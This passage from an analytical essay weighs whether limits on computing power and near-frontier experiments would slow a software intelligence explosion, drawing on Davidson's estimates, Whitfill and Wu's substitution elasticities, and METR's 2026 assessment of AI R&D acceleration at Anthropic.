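Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speedups of about 2 to 100 times. Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because a maximum below 30 times seems implausible to him, given how much extremely capable researchers could gain by designing better experiments, making them smaller and stopping them early. But that argument assumes large gains from better experiments, so it isn't independent evidence for them. He also cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight people, so the two forecasts share some of their evidence.

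Davidson gives two replies to the objection about near-frontier experiments. First, researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's computing power. Second, the size of training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power over the past decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But AI companies also hired many more researchers over that period, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

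He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as better software alone having the same effect as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000 within a year.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson returns to improvements that work best at large scale. He accepts that they count against such an explosion, but thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the measurements would include little progress that depended on larger runs. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether small experiments will be enough to find the next improvement.

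Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a broader reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that a clever experimenter could find answers in existing data, invent faster tests, run many unreliable tests in parallel or combine several tests in one. It could also skip the tests and build something that works under each of its ten best guesses. Engineers already do some of this with space probes, which they fit with as many instruments as possible because each launch is expensive.

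These methods work best when a good theory predicts what data each hypothesis would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. Someone who understood the theory could be confident in it before the 1919 eclipse confirmed it. Space engineers can also calculate how most parts of a probe will behave. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts whether a small change to a recipe will improve a large model's final score. Old data might suggest which changes to try, but researchers may still need new runs to measure small differences.

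The example of the Human Genome Project supports a more modest gain. Better methods let scientists map most of the genome in the project's last two years, yet the project finished only two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and 10% under budget.

### Whether researchers' work can substitute for computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labor and computing power using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate is based on how much computing power per employee changes when wages rise relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, labor and computing power are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either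 holds back research.

When Whitfill and Wu treated research as a combination of labor and raw computing power, they estimated a σ of 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. In Davidson's formula, a σ above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ, so thinking could speed up research without limit.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and estimated a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more or better labor alone would not speed up research.

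The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as models grew. Companies bought far more computing power per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for labor. But they did not cut back on near-frontier experiments as the price rose, which suggests that these experiments were hard to replace.

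Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for the split between research and training, from OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

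Even with better data, the answer would depend on how well researchers can choose and interpret small experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as:

E = x × (research computing power / training computing power)

The factor x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still predict the large-scale result. If a run with a thousandth of the computing power gives the same answer, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. If better researchers can raise it, they can run more experiments with the same computing power, so labor can substitute for computing power. If x stays fixed and the low estimate is right, extra labor soon adds nothing.

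In DataDecide, runs with about 2% of the computation ranked about 80% of pairs of recipes correctly. Measurements like these show how much x depends on the errors a team can accept. The test only included models with up to a billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well small runs predict results for today's largest models.

### What the evidence from 2026 can measure

AI companies have recently sped up, but the available data don't show how much of the increase came from better experiment choice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, had access to some of Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*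 (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and identifies the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

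AI can speed up research without choosing better experiments, by writing code faster, catching bugs before a run starts, and stopping failed runs early. The table shows two ways for a laboratory to double its rate of progress with the same computing power, assuming all improvements are worth the same.

| Situation | Runs per month | Hit rate | Improvements per month | Most that perfect choice could still add |
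|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5% | 5 | 20-fold |
| AI makes runs cheaper, so the team does more | 200 | 5% | 10 | 20-fold |
| AI chooses better runs | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10-fold |

Both changes would look the same in METR's measure of progress. But if AI has only made runs cheaper, all the potential gains from better experiment choice remain, whereas if AI already chooses experiments twice as well, the remaining factor is half as large.

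A little anecdotal evidence suggests that AI increases the number of experiments rather than their quality. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter reports that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. This is only one team, and it works on products rather than AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering work, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research work. Faster engineering could account for much of any acceleration even if the company's research judgment stayed the same.

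OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase, and these data show an even sharper change but have the same limitation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times faster after that. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms can all reduce loss, and better algorithms can come from running more experiments as well as from choosing them better.

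Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this kind of loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

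These statements are compatible, because researchers use computing power to find better algorithms. If a company's computing power grows faster than its largest training runs, it can run more near-frontier experiments and make faster algorithmic progress without choosing its experiments any better. Kaplan's evidence therefore shows that better algorithms matter a great deal, but not how much computing power it took to find them.

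To isolate the effect of better choice, a company could give several people and AI systems the same computing power and the same coding agent, let each choose its own experiments, and compare the resulting improvements in large models. TasteVal made a similar comparison on small research problems, but a company would have to repeat it at a much larger scale to learn whether the advantage of better choice carries over to its most expensive models.
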